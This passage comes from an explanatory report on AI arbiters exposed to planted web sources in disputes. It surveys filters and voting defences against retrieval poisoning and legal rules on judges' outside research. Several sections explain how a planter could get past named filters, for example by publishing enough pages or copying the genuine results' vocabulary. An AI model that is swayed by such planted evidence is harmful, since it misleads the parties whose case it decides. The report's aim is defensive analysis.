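| 20% | $37,500 |
| 50% | $9,000 |

If planting is rarely proved, the penalty has to be several times the sum in dispute, and a homeowner who couldn't pay $180,000 might not be deterred by it. The arbiter could instead decide the case against anyone caught planting. If each side starts with an even chance of winning, that costs the planter $25,000 on average and deters planting once the chance of proof is above about 27%. The threshold rises to 38% for a party who expects the other side to plant and get away with it, because that party has less to lose. A repeat litigant has more to lose, because being caught in one case could discredit its pages in every other. If the chain from the earlier example ran even a 2% risk in each of its 200 disputes, it would almost certainly be caught at least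 once.

Better detection is therefore more effective than a larger fine when planting is cheap and hard to prove. Perez-Richet and Skreta likewise find that detection helps most when faking costs little. In their model, detection helps even without a fine, because a decision-maker who sees the falsification trusts the result less. This result is also theoretical. The real chance of proving who paid for an anonymous forum post may be well below 20%.

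A heavy penalty also gives each side a reason to frame the other. If proven planting loses the case, a roofer who passes off clumsy fakes as the homeowner's work stands to gain $25,000. Before penalising anyone, the arbiter would need evidence of who ordered the pages, such as a payment or an account login. It couldn't rely on the pages favouring the homeowner, because a roofer framing the homeowner would write them that way too.

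## Which technical defences against planted sources work?

Planting sources is less effective if the arbiter can remove planted pages before reading them or limit how much any one page affects the answer. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey, sorts such defences by whether they act when the system retrieves documents, reranks them, writes the answer, or traces an error afterwards. For a dispute, sorting them by the assumptions they rely on about planted pages is more useful, because a party who knows the assumption can write pages that violate it.

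### Filters for unnatural text

Some early attacks on search programs used strings of words that a computer had picked to match a query, and the result read like gibberish. A perplexity test catches text of this kind by measuring how badly a language model predicts it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(word i | the words before it) )

N is the number of words. Ordinary prose scores low because each word is fairly predictable from the ones before it, while a jumble of words scores high. The filter discards any text that scores above a chosen limit.

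But language models write by choosing probable words, so a planted page that a model wrote will usually have low perplexity too. When He and colleagues compared Fact2Fiction's passages with genuine evidence, the two ranges of perplexity overlapped heavily. A limit strict enough to catch the planted passages would also discard much of the genuine evidence. A roofer's forum post full of jargon and spelling mistakes might even have higher perplexity than a planted page.

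### Filters for suspicious groups

Other filters compare the retrieved documents with each other. They turn each document into an embedding, group the embeddings and remove a group that looks planted. Choosing which group to remove is the hard part, because planted pages might stand out by disagreeing with the genuine ones or by resembling each other too closely.

TrustRAG, a filter from 2025, splits the retrieved documents into two groups and drops one. Qazi and colleagues say it drops the smaller group, while He and colleagues say it drops the denser one. If there are three near-identical planted pages and seven varied genuine ones, either rule removes the planted pages. If there are seven planted pages and three genuine ones, dropping the smaller group removes the genuine evidence.

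He and colleagues tested clustering of this type against Fact2Fiction, with planted passages equal to 1% of each collection. The share of verdicts that flipped fell from 42.4% to 26.0% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 26.6% on InFact. Clustering worked better against PoisonedRAG, cutting the rate on DEFAME from 33.5% to 10.0%. He and colleagues think Fact2Fiction is harder to filter out because it writes a separate answer to each sub-question, which makes its passages more varied. A roofer who covers the freezer test, the 2022 formula and the owners' complaints on different pages would gain the same advantage, even unintentionally.

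These figures count only complete reversals. Under Fact2Fiction, DEFAME gave a wrong verdict of some kind on 47.2% of the claims with the filter on and 55.8% without it. The filter may have caused some of the remaining errors by discarding genuine evidence along with the planted passages.

RAGDefender groups documents by shared vocabulary and then scores how isolated each one is. Its developers reported that it detected 94% of computer-optimised planted passages, but when Qazi and colleagues tested it on fluent false evidence written by a language model, it detected only 27 to 38%.

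Their own filter, GLAD, combines two scores. The first is a sentence's average similarity to the other retrieved sentences:

coherence(i) = average of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all other sentences j

Here vᵢ is the embedding of sentence i, and low coherence is suspicious. For the second score, GLAD sorts the sentences into three groups by vocabulary and treats the largest group as genuine. It penalises sentences that are far from that group or that belong to a small one. GLAD then keeps the ten least suspicious of 20 sentences. Discarding ten at random would remove about half of the planted ones, so the table includes that as a baseline.

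| Filter | Planted sentences removed |
|---|---|
| Discarding half at random (expected) | 50% |
| RAGDefender | 27–38% |
| TrustRAG | 54–72% |
| GLAD's vocabulary score alone | 17–27% |
| GLAD's coherence score alone | 57–78% |
| GLAD | 70–86% |

The vocabulary score alone did worse than chance because it tended to remove genuine evidence, but adding it to the other score improved the result. GLAD also did little harm when nobody had planted sources, changing the fact-checker's F1 score by at most 0.012.

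The detection rates measure how well each filter finds fluent false sentences in a set of search results. But because Qazi and colleagues contaminated only the training evidence, the rates don't show that GLAD would protect a trained arbiter from a newly published page. Nobody in the experiment tried to evade GLAD either, and Qazi and colleagues suggest that a planter could do so by using the vocabulary of the genuine results.

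### Too similar or too different?

Two filters from 2026 make opposite bets. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, remove the documents that agree too closely. Their filter retrieves twice as many documents as it needs, drops near-duplicates, groups the rest and gives each group a score:

suspicion = relevance to the question × log(size + 1) ÷ spread

The defence removes the group of documents with the highest score, so a large, tightly packed group that closely matches the question is removed first. This suits the attacks tested, because the planted documents were closer to each other than to the genuine ones in 896 of 900 cases. With five PoisonedRAG passages planted per question, the attack succeeded between 0.8% and 8.0% of the time on average across six models, depending on the set of questions.

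*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) filters out retrieved documents that affect a language model differently from the rest. It gives a separate model the question with and without each document, and records how the document changes the model's internal numbers. The filter finds the centre of these changes, discards documents far from it, and passes on at most about half of the retrieved documents. Quan and colleagues prove that this removes every planted document if planted documents make up less than half of the results and their effects on the model are clearly separate from those of genuine ones. The second condition is an assumption, and they don't claim that every false document meets it.

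A planter who knows which filter the arbiter uses can choose how many pages to publish to get past it. GuardRAG never removes a group of fewer than three pages, so it won't remove one or two planted pages, and in the ADMIT experiments one was sometimes enough to flip a verdict. To get past RAGSentinel, the planter needs at least half of the results, which is feasible when only four genuine pages discuss the membrane and frost.

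Both filters can also remove good evidence. If three strangers each describe cracks in a ring around the roof drain, GuardRAG may remove their posts because they form a tight group of similar texts. If five websites repeat the manufacturer's brochure and one laboratory has tested the membrane by freezing it, RAGSentinel may discard the laboratory's report. Similarity between texts is a poor guide to whether their authors are independent, and neither filter checks who the authors are.

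### Limiting the influence of each page

An arbiter can limit how much any one page affects its answer, instead of trying to detect planted pages. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question from each page separately and a program combines the answers. A planted page can spoil the answer drawn from it, but it can't make the other pages look out of date, because the model never reads them together.

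Suppose the arbiter asks whether the membrane cracks at −10 °C and retrieves ten pages, two of them planted by the roofer. From the eight genuine pages, the model answers "yes" six times and "no" twice. The planted pages add two more votes for "no", and "yes" still wins by six to four. In general, nothing the planted pages contain can change the result if, among the genuine pages:

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > number of planted pages

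In this case the lead is four and there are two planted pages. The guarantee holds even if the roofer knows exactly how the system works, an assurance the filters' test results don't provide. But if the roofer plants four of the ten pages and the six genuine ones split four to two, "no" wins by six to four. When half the pages were planted in their tests, Xiang and colleagues couldn't guarantee any correct answers. They point out that people couldn't answer reliably from such a set alone either.

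Most questions don't have a yes-or-no answer, so RobustRAG also has a version for free text. It extracts the keywords from each separate answer and keeps those that appear in enough of the answers. The model then writes its final answer from these keywords without seeing the pages again.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with two small models, using ten pages from a Google search for each question, at most one of them planted. For 69 to 71% of multiple-choice questions, they could prove that the answer would be correct whatever the planted page contained. For short free-text answers, the figure was 26 to 38%. These figures are for the worst case, and RobustRAG did much better against an actual attack. PoisonedRAG-style passages succeeded on 37 to 80% of the short-answer questions without the defence and on 3 to 15% with it.

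An arbiter that reads pages separately can miss the answer to a dispute, which often depends on two documents together. A 2021 complaint about cracks looks damning until the arbiter reads the data sheet, which mentions a change of formula in 2022. Neither page alone shows which version the crew used or whether the complaint applies to it. RobustRAG can show the model a few pages at a time, which recovered the seven points of accuracy that one version of the defence had lost. However, a planted page then also spoils the answer from the genuine pages in its group.

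*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem. Its system also answers from each page separately, but it uses those answers only to select pages. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. The main model then reads those pages together. If two sets are equally large, the system keeps the one with the higher-ranked pages. For example, if the top two results support the homeowner and the next two support the roofer, it keeps the homeowner's pages.

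When planted pages are at most a fifth of the results and the contradiction checker is accurate enough, the chance of selecting any planted page provably shrinks rapidly as the number of results grows. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with GPT-4o-mini on one set of questions about recent news, using ten pages.

| Defence | Nothing planted | First result planted | Tenth result planted |
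|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |

The planted pages in this test contained hidden instructions, which newer models resist more easily than they resist false evidence. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false statements. A later method, *PRA-RAG* (2026), draws several sets of three texts from eight search results and combines the model's internal representations of them. In its standard test, one of the eight results is planted (20%, rounded down).

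ReliabilityRAG prefers high-ranked pages on the assumption that search engines make the top places hard to reach. This is reasonable for a question about best-selling cars, but for one about an obscure membrane, a planted page may well rank first, and the tie-break would then favour the planter. In a case file, rank usually reflects only how closely a document matches the question, and the parties wrote most of the documents.

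Scarce evidence is a problem for voting too. In the earlier example of four genuine pages about frost and three planted ones, suppose the four genuine pages agree. If the arbiter reads five of the seven at random, there is a 29% chance that it will read all three planted pages, giving the planter a majority of three to two. With two more planted pages, the planter would have five of the nine pages and a majority overall. Inside a closed record, the arbiter could group everything a party submitted, so that ten statements from the roofer's crew count as one vote, but with two parties the vote would then be tied at one to one.

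### Investigating the source

A fact-checker who doubts a page looks for other evidence about the claim and finds out who published it. Schlichtkrull tested whether models use such checks well. He drafted 60 fictional scenarios about charity, finance, health, law, politics and useless products with an AI model, then edited them for plausibility. In each scenario, a research agent had found a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for its user. Sometimes the agent also received a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of its source, or both.

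The table shows how often four of the 19 models passed the misleading content on.

| Model | Unaided | With a fact-check | With a source warning | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

The source warning helped all 19 models more than the fact-check did. This may be because a fact-check leaves the model with two conflicting accounts, while a warning gives it a reason to prefer one. Larger models did not reliably do better. With a fact-check, Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of its family in the test, passed along 3.3% of the documents, compared with 20.0% for the 405B version.

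Schlichtkrull wrote the fact-checks and warnings himself, so the agents always had accurate ones and never had to search for them. All 60 documents were misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The experiment shows that models respond strongly to a good warning, but not how often they could produce one about a roofing website or whether they would ignore a false warning about an honest laboratory.

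That last question matters because a party can also plant the material an arbiter uses to check a source. The roofer could publish a "consumer alert" about the two-person laboratory instead of disputing its freezer test, and an arbiter that looked up the laboratory would find the alert first. Conversely, the invented Northern Institute for Roofing Materials would look respectable if two other planted sites praised its work, much like the arrangement that succeeded most often in SearchGEO. Schlichtkrull acknowledges that attackers could contaminate the evidence on which fact-checking systems rely.

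Small or new publishers are especially exposed, since few people have written about them. If an arbiter searches the open web for the reputation of the laboratory that tested a membrane, it meets the same data void as when it searched for the membrane. It would do better to consult records that neither party can easily add to or change, such as a company register or an accreditation body's list of approved laboratories. These can confirm that a laboratory exists and who runs it, though a genuine laboratory can still issue a bad report.

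Source checks also take time, and Schlichtkrull proposes that agents first select the claims worth checking. An arbiter can do this quite precisely. If it would reach the same answer to the frost question without a page, it doesn't need to investigate that page's author.

### Warning or retraining the model

The simplest defence is to tell the model to be careful. In SearchGEO, Chen, Ren and colleagues prompted three models to scrutinise sources, compare them with each other and look for hidden instructions. They adapted the prompt from the guidance of OWASP, a software security nonprofit.

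| Model | Planting succeeded without the prompt | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% |

The prompt is worth using, but the most easily misled model benefited least. Chen, Ren and colleagues conclude that a prompt can only supplement checks on where pages came from, whether they are independent and whether their citations are valid. They did not build or test such checks.

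Schuster and colleagues tried using a prompt to counter models' tendency to believe a statement more when it appears twice. They told the models to assess the credibility of each source and not to let repetition influence their choice. This reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the preferences the models had shown when each statement appeared once.

Retraining worked better. Schuster and colleagues made a copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and trained it to answer as the original did when it saw each of two conflicting tables once, even if one of the tables now appeared twice. The training minimised:

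0.2 × D(original, copy; no repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition, copy with repetition)

D measures the difference between two sets of answer probabilities. The first term keeps the copy's ordinary preferences close to the original's, and the second trains it to ignore the repeated table. The researchers combined the training with a prompt about credibility and averaged the results over seven runs.

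Repeating a table with no named source shifted the original model's preference away from a conflicting government source by 45.9 percentage points. Retraining reduced this shift by 79.2%, to 9.6 points. The retrained model kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government source, and the training generalised to kinds of source it had not included.

This is good evidence that developers can train the habit out of a model, at least a small one choosing between two values at once. However, the repeated tables were exact copies, and Schuster and colleagues note that deleting duplicates would have worked in their test. They did not test whether the retrained model would treat three reworded versions of one complaint as a single source.

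### Proving where a file came from

The defences so far use a document's content or reputation to infer whether someone planted it. Provenance tools offer direct evidence of the document's history, but each one establishes only a narrow fact about it.

Content Credentials are signed records that accompany a photo, video or document. They follow an open standard from C2PA, an industry coalition. A camera or editing program computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and uses a secret key to sign the hash and details such as the device used and the edits made. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature against the signer's public key. If someone has changed even one character since the file was signed, the hashes won't match.

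Signatures help an arbiter most against altered documents, which did the most damage on average in the GPE experiments. If the manufacturer had signed its data sheet, the roofer could not have changed "−10 °C" to "−20 °C" without invalidating the signature. The roofer could still remove the signature and submit an unsigned copy. Most files were never signed, so a missing signature is weak evidence of forgery unless the manufacturer is known to sign all its data sheets.

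A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed this exact file, but not that the contents are true. The foreman's phone might sign a photo of a wet grey surface on 3 March, with a trusted timestamp from an outside service. The arbiter would then know that he hadn't made the file in June, but not whether the photo shows the homeowner's roof, or the second coat rather than the first. He could have photographed a print or a screen. The Northern Institute for Roofing Materials could also sign its invented report with a valid key of its own.

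Web archives can show that a page existed by a certain date. When the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves a page, it records what its software received from that address at that time. The page may be much older than the copy, since archives visit obscure sites rarely and miss many pages altogether. Anyone can ask the Wayback Machine to save a page, so an honest laboratory can show that its report existed by a given date. A planter can also get a dated copy of a false page on the day it is published, but that copy proves only that the planter had written the page by then.

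The registration record for a web address usually shows when someone first registered it, though often not who owns it now. Public logs of websites' security certificates, which are hard to backdate, provide a second date. A recent date is more useful to the arbiter than an old one. If someone registered the Northern Institute's address three weeks after the roof leaked, its claim to have tested membranes since 2009 needs explaining. A 2009 registration date would do less to support that claim, because someone who buys an old address can keep its original date.

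## What procedures keep facts found outside the record fair?

An archived copy can show when a page appeared, but the party whose case the page hurts is often better able to explain what is wrong with it. Courts have long restricted what judges and arbitrators may look up on their own, largely to give the parties a chance to point out such problems.

In a New York dispute of the 1920s, a buyer refused to pay for 8,000 cases of bamboo skewers from China, partly because of their quality. After the hearings, the arbitrator gave samples to his own salesmen, who reported that nobody would use them. He also made inquiries at the city's markets. He did all this without telling either side, then ruled for the buyer. In *Stefano Berizzi Co. v. Krausz*, Cardozo (1925), writing for New York's highest court, held that the award could not stand, even though the arbitrator had acted in good faith. If the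 seller had been told, it could have argued that bamboo skewers are naturally rougher than machine-made ones, and that buyers may just have preferred the other type.

Cardozo allowed exceptions when a fact is trivial or nobody could reasonably contest it, as with a measurement, and when the parties agree to let the arbitrator investigate.

### Judicial notice and internet research

US federal courts have a similar exception called judicial notice, which lets a judge accept a fact without evidence from either side. *Article II. Judicial Notice (Rule 201)* (Elias, Muller and colleagues, 2025) reprints the federal rule, which covers only facts beyond reasonable dispute, either because people in the area generally know them or because anyone can readily check them in sources "whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned". A party who asks in time has a right to be heard, even if the judge has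 already taken notice. The standard has to be high because the jury in a civil case must accept a noticed fact as conclusive.

Last winter's temperature at the nearest weather station would probably qualify, but a claim about whether the membrane cracks in frost would not, because the few pages on the subject contradict each other.

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest US lawyers' organisation, applied these principles to the web in Formal Opinion 478, an advisory opinion from December 2017. ABA Journal's *May judges search the internet for facts?* describes several of its examples. In one, a restaurant worker sues for overtime, and the restaurant's lawyer says its short opening hours make the claim impossible. The judge looks online and finds that the restaurant is open 15 hours a day, seven days a week. This is improper because the hours are central to the case, and the judge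 should have asked the parties for evidence. The website may well be right, but it might show this year's hours when the worker left last year.

The frost question is closer to another of the ABA's examples, in which experts disagree about what caused a fire and the judge's clerk summarises articles on how to investigate fires. The ABA considers this improper too, because the articles bear directly on the disputed cause, even though they may look like general background. Gurevich's *How Far Can the Bench Go?* quotes the opinion's main criterion, which is whether the information "is of factual consequence in determining the case". If it is, the parties must be able to test it.

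A judge can't avoid the rule against researching a case's facts online by having someone else search. McKoski, a retired Illinois judge, points out in *Opinion warns against judges doing online research on facts related to cases* that judges must make reasonable efforts to stop their staff from doing this research. McKoski adds that any fact a judge finds will help one party and hurt the other, which can make the judge look biased.

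### The argument over Rowe v. Gibson

Refusing to look things up can also be unfair. Jeffrey Rowe, an Indiana prisoner with acid reflux, received the drug Zantac at 9:30 in the morning and 9:30 at night, but the prison served his meals at 4 a.m. and 4 p.m. He swore that this left him in pain for hours after eating. A prison doctor, one of the defendants in Rowe's lawsuit, swore that the timing made no difference. Rowe had no lawyer or expert witness, and the judge ruled against him without a trial.

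Writing for a federal appeals court in *Rowe v. Gibson*, Posner (2015) reversed this part of the decision. He had consulted several websites, including those of Zantac's manufacturer and the Mayo Clinic, a well-known US hospital. The manufacturer advised taking the pill 30 to 60 minutes before food to prevent symptoms. Posner argued that courts shouldn't accept feeble evidence merely because the other side has no practical way to answer it. He did not treat the websites as conclusive, and he insisted that Rowe's own evidence was enough to justify a trial. The defendants could still try to rebut anything he had found.

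Judge David Hamilton dissented on this point. He thought the research had decided the appeal and turned the court into an advocate for one side. He also objected that Posner gave other judges no guidance on how much to search or how reliable a website must be. He read the same websites differently from Posner, too. The Mayo Clinic told long-term reflux patients to take the pill twice a day without mentioning meals, which Hamilton thought matched the doctor's evidence. Nobody had planted these pages, yet two experienced judges drew opposite conclusions from them, and the doctor had not had a chance to comment on them.

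Hamilton warned that if judges do their own research, "parties will need to plan for it". He meant that they would spend time and money preparing for whatever a judge might find. On the open web, parties can also publish something for the judge to find.

Foley & Lardner's *Split Circuit* reports that the court then split 4–4 on whether to rehear the case, with Posner and Hamilton on opposite sides, which left Posner's opinion standing. His argument is persuasive when one side can't afford to produce evidence, as may be true of a homeowner who needs a laboratory test. But Zantac was a common, well-documented drug, and its manufacturer had no stake in the timing of Rowe's pills. Only a few pages discuss the membrane and frost, and the disputants may have written some of them.

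### Awards challenged because an arbitrator searched alone

Arbitrators often have more freedom than judges in establishing facts, but courts still expect them to let the parties comment on them. CMS Law-Now's *Arbitrator breached duty to act fairly* (2018) describes a dispute between two English football clubs, Fleetwood Town and AFC Fylde, over a player's transfer. The arbitrator had to decide whether certain international rules applied to a domestic dispute. He asked a Football Association official and searched the internet without telling the clubs, then ordered Fleetwood to pay compensation.

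The High Court in London found this a serious irregularity. Fleetwood only had to show that the arbitrator might have reached a different conclusion after hearing from the clubs, and that the alternative was reasonably arguable, not that it would have won. The court sent the award back to the same arbitrator to reconsider, which saved the clubs the cost of starting again.

A German court was more tolerant. Allen & Overy's *Can arbitrators rely on their own internet research in an award?* describes an award of about €140 million to an Austrian drug company against a Taiwanese biotech firm. After the proceedings closed, the arbitrators consulted a German health insurance website and used it to justify a drug-pricing method in their damages calculation. The Frankfurt court upheld the award because the method was well established in German case law, so the losing firm could have anticipated it.

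Allen & Overy object that a party who could have anticipated a fact may still want to dispute what it means. The two readings of the Mayo Clinic's advice are an example. BGH's *Aufhebung eines inländischen Schiedsspruchs* (2021), a later decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice in the Frankfurt case, holds that a court can itself violate a party's right to be heard by upholding an award despite a complaint about a decisive violation by the arbitrators. Relying on a page the parties never saw is therefore risky even in Germany.

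The German case took place under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which allow arbitrators to establish the facts "by all appropriate means". But the ICC secretariat's guide tells arbitrators who obtain relevant information from outside the proceedings to let the parties comment on it. French courts apply the same principle.

### Wikipedia and the Irish courts

These challenges were possible because the arbitrators' research became known, but private reading can also influence a judgment without appearing in it. Thompson, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning*, tested this with a randomised experiment on Irish courts. Law students and staff wrote Wikipedia articles on 154 decisions of the Irish Supreme Court. The researchers paired similar decisions, published the article on one randomly chosen decision from each pair, and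 held back the other. They published most of these 77 articles in May 2020 and counted citations until the end of that year.

Across all the courts studied, publishing an article about a decision raised its citations by 0.12 a month, or 23%, though this result was only marginally significant (p = 0.074). The effect was much clearer in the High Court, which hears cases for the first time. Citations there rose by about 0.13 a month from a base of 0.19, or 66%. The researchers found no significant effect in the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court. They suggest that time pressure explains the difference, since the High Court had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments and the higher courts had one for every 26.

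The articles also affected the judges' wording. Judgments that cited the decisions became more similar to the published articles than to the unpublished ones, so people weren't using Wikipedia only to find the original decision. The extra citations mostly supported the judge's reasoning or gave background, and hardly any were to decisions the judge distinguished. Thompson and colleagues take this as a sign that judges or their staff used the articles, but without the lawyers' filings they couldn't rule out that lawyers had passed the material on.

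The experiment concerned law, not disputed facts, and it didn't measure whether anyone won a case because of an article. The articles were written in good faith, but if honest summaries can change what busy judges cite, slanted ones might too. The conditions would have favoured someone planting sources, because Wikipedia had fewer than ten articles on Irish cases before the experiment.

### What these rules mean for an AI arbiter

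An AI arbiter can keep a much better record of its reading than a judge can. Thompson and colleagues needed 154 articles and a statistical analysis to detect Wikipedia's influence on judges, whereas software can log every query it sends and every page it opens. The log should include a copy of each page as the arbiter read it, because the page's author may later change or delete it.

A human arbitrator who signs the award should treat the model's searches as their own. The ABA wrote its rule about staff for human employees, and Gurevich notes that it isn't clear whether the opinion covers arbitrators. But the reason for the rule applies equally to software, since the skewer seller would have been no better off if a search agent had made the inquiries instead of a salesman.

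The parties can agree to let an AI arbiter search, as Cardozo's exception for consent suggests, but they should still have the chance to answer what the search finds. A homeowner who accepts web search at the start of a case can't know that the arbiter will rely on a page about the wrong version of the membrane.

The right to reply exposes some problems with a source better than others. The homeowner can easily point out that a freezer test covered the 2022 formula and the crew used the older one. But if the page is an anonymous account of a roof that survived a hard winter, the homeowner may have no way to find out who wrote it. The arbiter should then be willing to give the page little weight even though nobody has refuted it.

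### Four procedures compared

These rules suggest four ways for an AI arbiter to handle outside facts. The comparison below is based on the legal cases and experiments described earlier, not on tests of the procedures themselves.

| Procedure | Planting it stops | Truth it gives up | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide on the record alone | Web pages that no party submits | Facts that neither party finds or can afford to prove | The parties must gather all the evidence |
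| Agree sources in advance | New pages on any other site | Facts that the agreed sources don't cover | Negotiating the list and protecting the sources on it |
| Search and disclose every source | Pages that the other party can expose | Little, if the other party can reply well | Time to read and answer the sources |
| Search an archive frozen before the dispute | Pages written or changed after the freeze | Later tests, recalls and reports | Building and storing the archive |

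If the arbiter uses only the record, a planted web page can still get in, but a party has to submit it and answer questions about it. This doesn't stop a backdated day sheet or a doctored data sheet, and it doesn't help a party like Rowe. The arbiter can help by asking for missing evidence, as the ABA recommends in the restaurant example. For example, it could order the roofer to produce the data sheet directly from the manufacturer.

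**Agreed sources.** The parties might agree to use the national weather service for temperatures and an accreditation body's register for laboratories. Both would then know where the arbiter will look, but so would anyone who wants to corrupt the source. Naming a single source makes it a more valuable target, like the map in the Myrnohrad bet. Naming three sources and requiring two to agree would be safer. If each had an independent 2% chance of being corrupted, the chance that at least two were would be only about 0.1%. This advantage disappears if all three copy their data from the same place.

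If the parties choose the sources after the roof has leaked, each side can work out which ones favour it and will reject the others. Choosing them in the original contract avoids this, but the roofer probably drafts that contract and knows far more about roofing websites than the homeowner does. An arbitration body could instead publish a standard list for each trade and let either party object.

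Having the arbiter search and disclose what it finds to the parties is the closest procedure to what courts expect of a human arbitrator who looks something up. Searching can turn up the original of a doctored data sheet, and disclosure gives the other party a chance to spot mistakes. The arbiter should also disclose relevant pages it read and rejected, since these may contain the best rebuttal to the pages it accepted.

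Replying to the sources an arbiter finds takes work, though. Suppose an arbiter opens 40 pages and relies on five. If each page takes half an hour to check, the five take two and a half hours and all 40 take 20 hours. A party could exploit this by publishing dozens of pages for the other side to answer. The arbiter should therefore disclose every page it opened but identify the few that matter to its decision. Checking even those few may be too much work in a dispute over $300.

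Telling the parties which pages matter, and why, also helps a party who plants sources. Fact2Fiction used a fact-checker's published reasons to choose where to concentrate its false evidence. An arbiter can limit this by finishing its web searches before it discloses anything. The parties can still reply with new evidence, but they have to submit it under their own names. This protects the current case, though the disclosed reasons can still help someone plant sources for the next one.

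An arbiter could search a frozen archive, a copy of the web saved before the dispute began. Like any check on dates, this would keep out pages written for the case, but not old marketing or pages that a disputant, such as a roofing chain, planted years earlier.

The archive's date is difficult to choose. An archive from before the crew applied the coating would contain nothing about the winter in which the roof leaked. One from the day the homeowner filed the claim could include pages the homeowner planted in the months after the leak. The date of the leak is a reasonable compromise for evidence about the product. Weather data can come from an official source at any time. If a laboratory tests the membrane later, the homeowner can submit the report as evidence.

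The archive's keeper should also save pages at unpredictable times, because a predictable schedule would let a planter time an edit, as in Carlini and colleagues' Wikipedia example. Public web archives miss many small sites, so they are a poor substitute for a purpose-built archive.

A good design would probably combine these procedures. On the second coat, the arbiter should rely on the record and perhaps a sample cut from the roof. It can take the winter's temperatures from agreed sources. On frost damage, it could search a frozen archive, disclose what it finds and let both sides reply.

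### Guidance and law on AI in arbitration

The American Arbitration Association avoids most of these problems by limiting its AI Arbitrator to the record. It also says the system's draft award cites the record. The human arbitrator can therefore look for factual statements without citations, which may have come from the model's training. The parties can't make this check before the award because they don't see the draft.

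The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), a professional body based in London, gives more general advice in its *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025, updated that September). The guideline includes a template agreement and a template procedural order, in which parties and arbitrators could set rules for searching. According to Blakes' *Ciarb Issues Its First Guidelines for the Use of AI in Arbitration*, arbitrators who rule on the use of an AI tool should consider the quality of its data and how its output relates to the record. This would give a party grounds to object to a tool that mixes web pages with the evidence.

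HFW's *New Ciarb Guidelines on the Use of AI in Arbitration* reports that arbitrators should always verify AI-generated information independently and must not delegate their decisions to AI. The advice on verification is sensible, but an arbitrator who follows it by searching the web in private could repeat the mistake made in the Fleetwood case. Arbitrators should check the output against the record or show the parties what the search found.

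Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026) lists short guidance on AI from Stockholm's arbitral institution in 2024 and a note from Vienna's in 2025. As of February 2026, an ICC task force had not yet published its results, and the London Court of International Arbitration had no official AI code. Lewis Silkin's *AI in Arbitration* (April 2026) describes other institutions as more cautious than the AAA in deploying AI.

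The European Union's AI Act goes further on manipulated data. AI systems that help judicial authorities research facts and apply the law are high-risk under the Act, as are similar systems used in alternative dispute resolution. Providers must build logging and human oversight into these systems and, where appropriate, protect them against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors. A planted page could well count as such an input, but the Act doesn't set out a procedure for letting parties answer outside facts.

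Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a developer should check the text in force before relying on the earlier date.

Heep, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *A Human in the Loop*, also discuss limits on decisions made solely by automated means, including rights to human intervention and to contest the outcome. These limits come from the GDPR, the EU data protection law that has applied since 2018, not from the AI Act. Heep and colleagues consider it an open question whether national courts will treat AI-assisted awards differently from others. But in many countries, a party that loses because of a web page it never saw could already challenge the award, whether a person or a model found the page.
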